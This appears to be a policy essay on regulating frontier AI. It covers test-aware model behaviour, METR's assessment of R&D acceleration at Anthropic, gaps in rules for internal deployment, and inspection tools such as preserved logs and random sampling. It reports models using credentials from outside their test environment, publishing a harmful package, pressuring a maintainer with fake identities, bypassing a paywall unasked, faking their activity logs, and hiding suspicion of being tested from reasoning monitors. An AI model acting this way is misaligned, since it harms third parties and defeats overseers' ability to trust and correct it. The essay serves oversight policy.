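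Without such an experiment, an improved score is hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to respect limits, or the model may be better at recognizing tests. Anthropic says that the suspicion makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

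A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5, for example, published a harmful software package after deciding that its environment was simulated. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that tests show a model's best behavior, since a model that wrongly believes nothing is real may do damage that it would avoid in ordinary work.

Testers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading its reasoning, the text it writes while planning its actions. Developers also commonly use one model to monitor another by reading that text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that make this monitoring possible. They found many of these properties weakening in AISI's tests of frontier models, some faster than they had expected. If models stop writing down their suspicions, measured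 evaluation awareness could fall while actual awareness increased.

### What Volkswagen's road tests showed

Regulators have dealt before with a product that performed better when tested than in normal use. American rules limited how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car could emit in a laboratory test, which ran the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

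More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the software detected all of them. Engineers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit that had expected American diesels to be clean. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times.

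Volkswagen did not admit to using software to cheat on emissions tests until September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. Outside tests had supplied the evidence, but it took a regulator with the power to block sales to get an explanation.

AI models are harder to test than Volkswagen's cars were. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized the test, but a model may learn during training to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer can report a misleading result. The outside engineers who tested the cars also had an instrument that measured nitrogen oxide directly. They could study a Passat without Volkswagen's help, but outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

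The closest AI equivalent of a road test gives a model real tools and internet access, which can put people outside the test at risk. AISI learned this in 2026, after it gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions one of these cases, in which Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations had not found evidence of real-world harm.

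AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, reassessed their design, and resumed most of its work. These changes were clearly necessary, but restricting internet access may make a test less like real use and easier for the model to recognize as a test, so testers can't maximize both realism and security.

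### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outsider who can't easily recreate real conditions can instead ask to see what has happened inside the company. The nonprofit evaluator METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. Such a speedup isn't misbehavior, but it resembles subtle misbehavior in that no customer could notice it.

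The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

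Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. One input, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup.

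*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. A regulator that relied on public releases would not have had the data to rule it out.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Helping them go faster is a real risk,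 and arguably a safety risk too, but it would not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that could keep it secret.

METR could at least say that something was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

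In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

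The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but was not on the team and did not see the redacted evidence. She concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

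METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3, so measuring to the second decimal place would not have settled the question. A regulator would learn more from the company's private estimate and its range than from a statement that the estimate was above or below the threshold.

In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was small and not detailed enough. But METR still needs the company's cooperation, and partway through the autumn assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

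Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models and read their reasoning for its first report on risks from agents inside AI companies. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's statement that the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Deep access is evidently practical at several companies, but all four gave it voluntarily.

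### Models that never leave the company

When a company uses a model only internally, regulators cannot learn about its harms from public testimony, complaints or outside research. They have to rely on company reports, whistleblowers and whatever inspection the law or the company allows.

Internal models may also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use versions without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Staff may let these models read private code, start training runs or direct other models. The company may keep modifying them, so an assessment in January can be out of date by March even if each change seemed too minor to report.

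During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts, which nobody had asked it to do, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. Anthropic said Claude had not accessed voter records. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another case, discussed in the company's August risk report, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Nobody outside the company could have reported that case. An outside review in 2026 also found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own agents.

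Kwon and Casper argue that regulators face a circular problem. Normally an agency first works out whether its rules cover a company's activity and then demands information. To establish that the rules cover an internal model, however, the agency may need to know how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how staff use it. Only the company has those facts, and the agency can't demand them until it has shown that the rules apply.

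The laws they compared each break only part of the circle:

| | How the regulator learns who is covered | What it receives about purely internal models |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No registration | Quarterly summaries of risk, and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers register every two years | Quarterly summaries of risk, and incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers notify the Commission when a model passes a computing threshold | A general safety framework, and reports of serious incidents |
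| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No registration | Code, data and model weights, but only on request |

The federal bill would give officials the deepest access, but they would have to know whom to ask. Its penalties also depend on release, so officials could not enforce its rules against a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act would cover most internal models that do operational work, since connecting a model to tools and company systems can count as putting it on the market. That reading is untested, and a company must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities only when it places the model on the market.

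The circular argument is weaker for companies than for models. Officials know who the few frontier developers are. A small, secretive developer could escape notice, though it would have trouble hiding the purchase of enough chips to train a frontier model. But officials can't easily find out whether a known company has a new model, or whether its staff have started to rely on it.

California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively." METR's work suggests a clearer trigger. It dated internal models by the day they became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let it place them on the same timeline as public releases. A law could require a company to notify the regulator on that day, with a second trigger for powerful models that only a small team uses. The regulator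 would then know that the model existed and could ask about it.

### Records of what models have done

Once an agency knows about a model, it still has to find out how the model behaves. Several kinds of inspection could help, each with different weaknesses and costs.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Privacy | Security | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | Evidence disappears before anyone asks | Long storage of private conversations | Logs may contain passwords or working attacks | Company controls the records |
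| Unannounced sampling of real use | Models recognize tests | Officials may read customers' work | More people handle secrets | Agency chooses the sample |
| Resident government evaluators | Agency doesn't know what exists or what to ask | Broad exposure to staff and user data | More people with inside access | May grow too close to the company |
| Borrowed experts | Agency lacks skills | Depends on their access | Outsiders need vetting | May want future work or access |
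| Protected contact with staff | Documents omit doubts and informal decisions | Company may identify the source | Staff may reveal more than necessary | Reduces reliance on management |

Old logs helped solve several of the 2026 incidents, in some cases months after they began, which is a strong reason to preserve them. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost much of that evidence. Keeping logs for a year would have covered every incident described earlier.

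An agency also needs to know that nobody has changed the logs. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity records, so a separate system that agents can't write to should keep the originals. The company could also send the agency a *cryptographic hash* of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from the logs that changes if even one character is altered. If the agency later demanded the logs, it could recalculate the hash and check that it matched the one it had received. The hash reveals no private conversations, but it can't show that the logs were complete to begin with.

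Sampling real use addresses evaluation awareness more directly than a better test would. If an agency randomly picks runs that have already finished, the model can't have known during those runs which ones someone would read. A model that knew about the sampling might behave well in every run, which would be a good result.

A random sample of 30,000 real runs has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs. At ten minutes per run, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year. Software could reduce that time, but it would miss some cases. Road tests of Volkswagen cars support the principle of examining behavior in real use, but they don't show that a reader could recognize misbehavior in a transcript as reliably as an instrument measures exhaust.

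The main objection is privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health and companies let agents work on unpublished products. An agency could start with runs in which the developer's own staff use a model for research, since these contain few customer secrets and involve the models that other channels miss. For public products, software on the company's premises could remove names and search the sampled runs, with officials reading only the runs it flags.

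The company could still cheat by leaving runs off the list the agency draws from. The agency could check for this by comparing the number of listed runs with the company's computing records. A large amount of unexplained computing would give the agency something specific to ask about, though it wouldn't prove misconduct.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators on site every day could hear about a new model without waiting for a notice and ask why a test had resumed after an alert.

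Nuclear power offers a precedent. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at plants and gives them real-time access to monitoring data. The commission also normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site, so that they are less likely to identify with the people they inspect. AI evaluators might need shorter terms and a waiting period before taking a job with a company they evaluated, because developers pay much more than the government and have already tried to hire from METR, an AI evaluation organization.

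Some evidence suggests that such an arrangement can work at an AI company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. A government evaluator would need the right to send unredacted findings to the agency, because otherwise the company could block the most important ones.

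A basic presence looks feasible to staff. Keeping a team the size of METR's at each of five developers all year would take about 13 people. But METR spent eleven weeks on essentially one question. An agency that also wanted its residents to watch for hacking, deception and failures of monitoring would need many more people, and the AI Office already has trouble finding enough staff.

Agencies can get some of the expertise they lack from outside specialists. METR works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. The Office may also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Using outside experts is quicker than recruiting, and the same specialists can help several governments. But an agency that always relied on them might be unable to tell when they were wrong. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies build up their own skills by doing evaluations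 themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Even without equity, an evaluator that depends on the company for access has a conflict of interest. An agency could reduce this dependence by using its own legal powers to secure access for experts, so that the company couldn't punish a critical report by refusing them next time. METR said after an earlier pilot review that its methods would not be robust to a developer that tried to game them. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

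Finally, evaluators need private interviews with staff, as auditors do. METR's interviews at Anthropic gave it explanations that it could not have gotten from a chart. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Their disagreement was also useful, since an official company answer would probably have given only one explanation.

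OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests why employees may hesitate to talk to evaluators. A law could protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions, even if they report no violation. It could still let companies restrict details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, as long as a cleared official could hear those details.

Evaluators are also more likely to learn about a hidden problem if they interview more people. Suppose that five of a company's 200 safety and research staff know about an alert that managers ignored. If evaluators interview 15 people at random, they have a 33% chance of including at least one of the five. With 60 interviews, the chance rises to 84%. Interviewing more people also helps protect anyone who mentions the alert, because the company would have 60 possible sources instead of 15.
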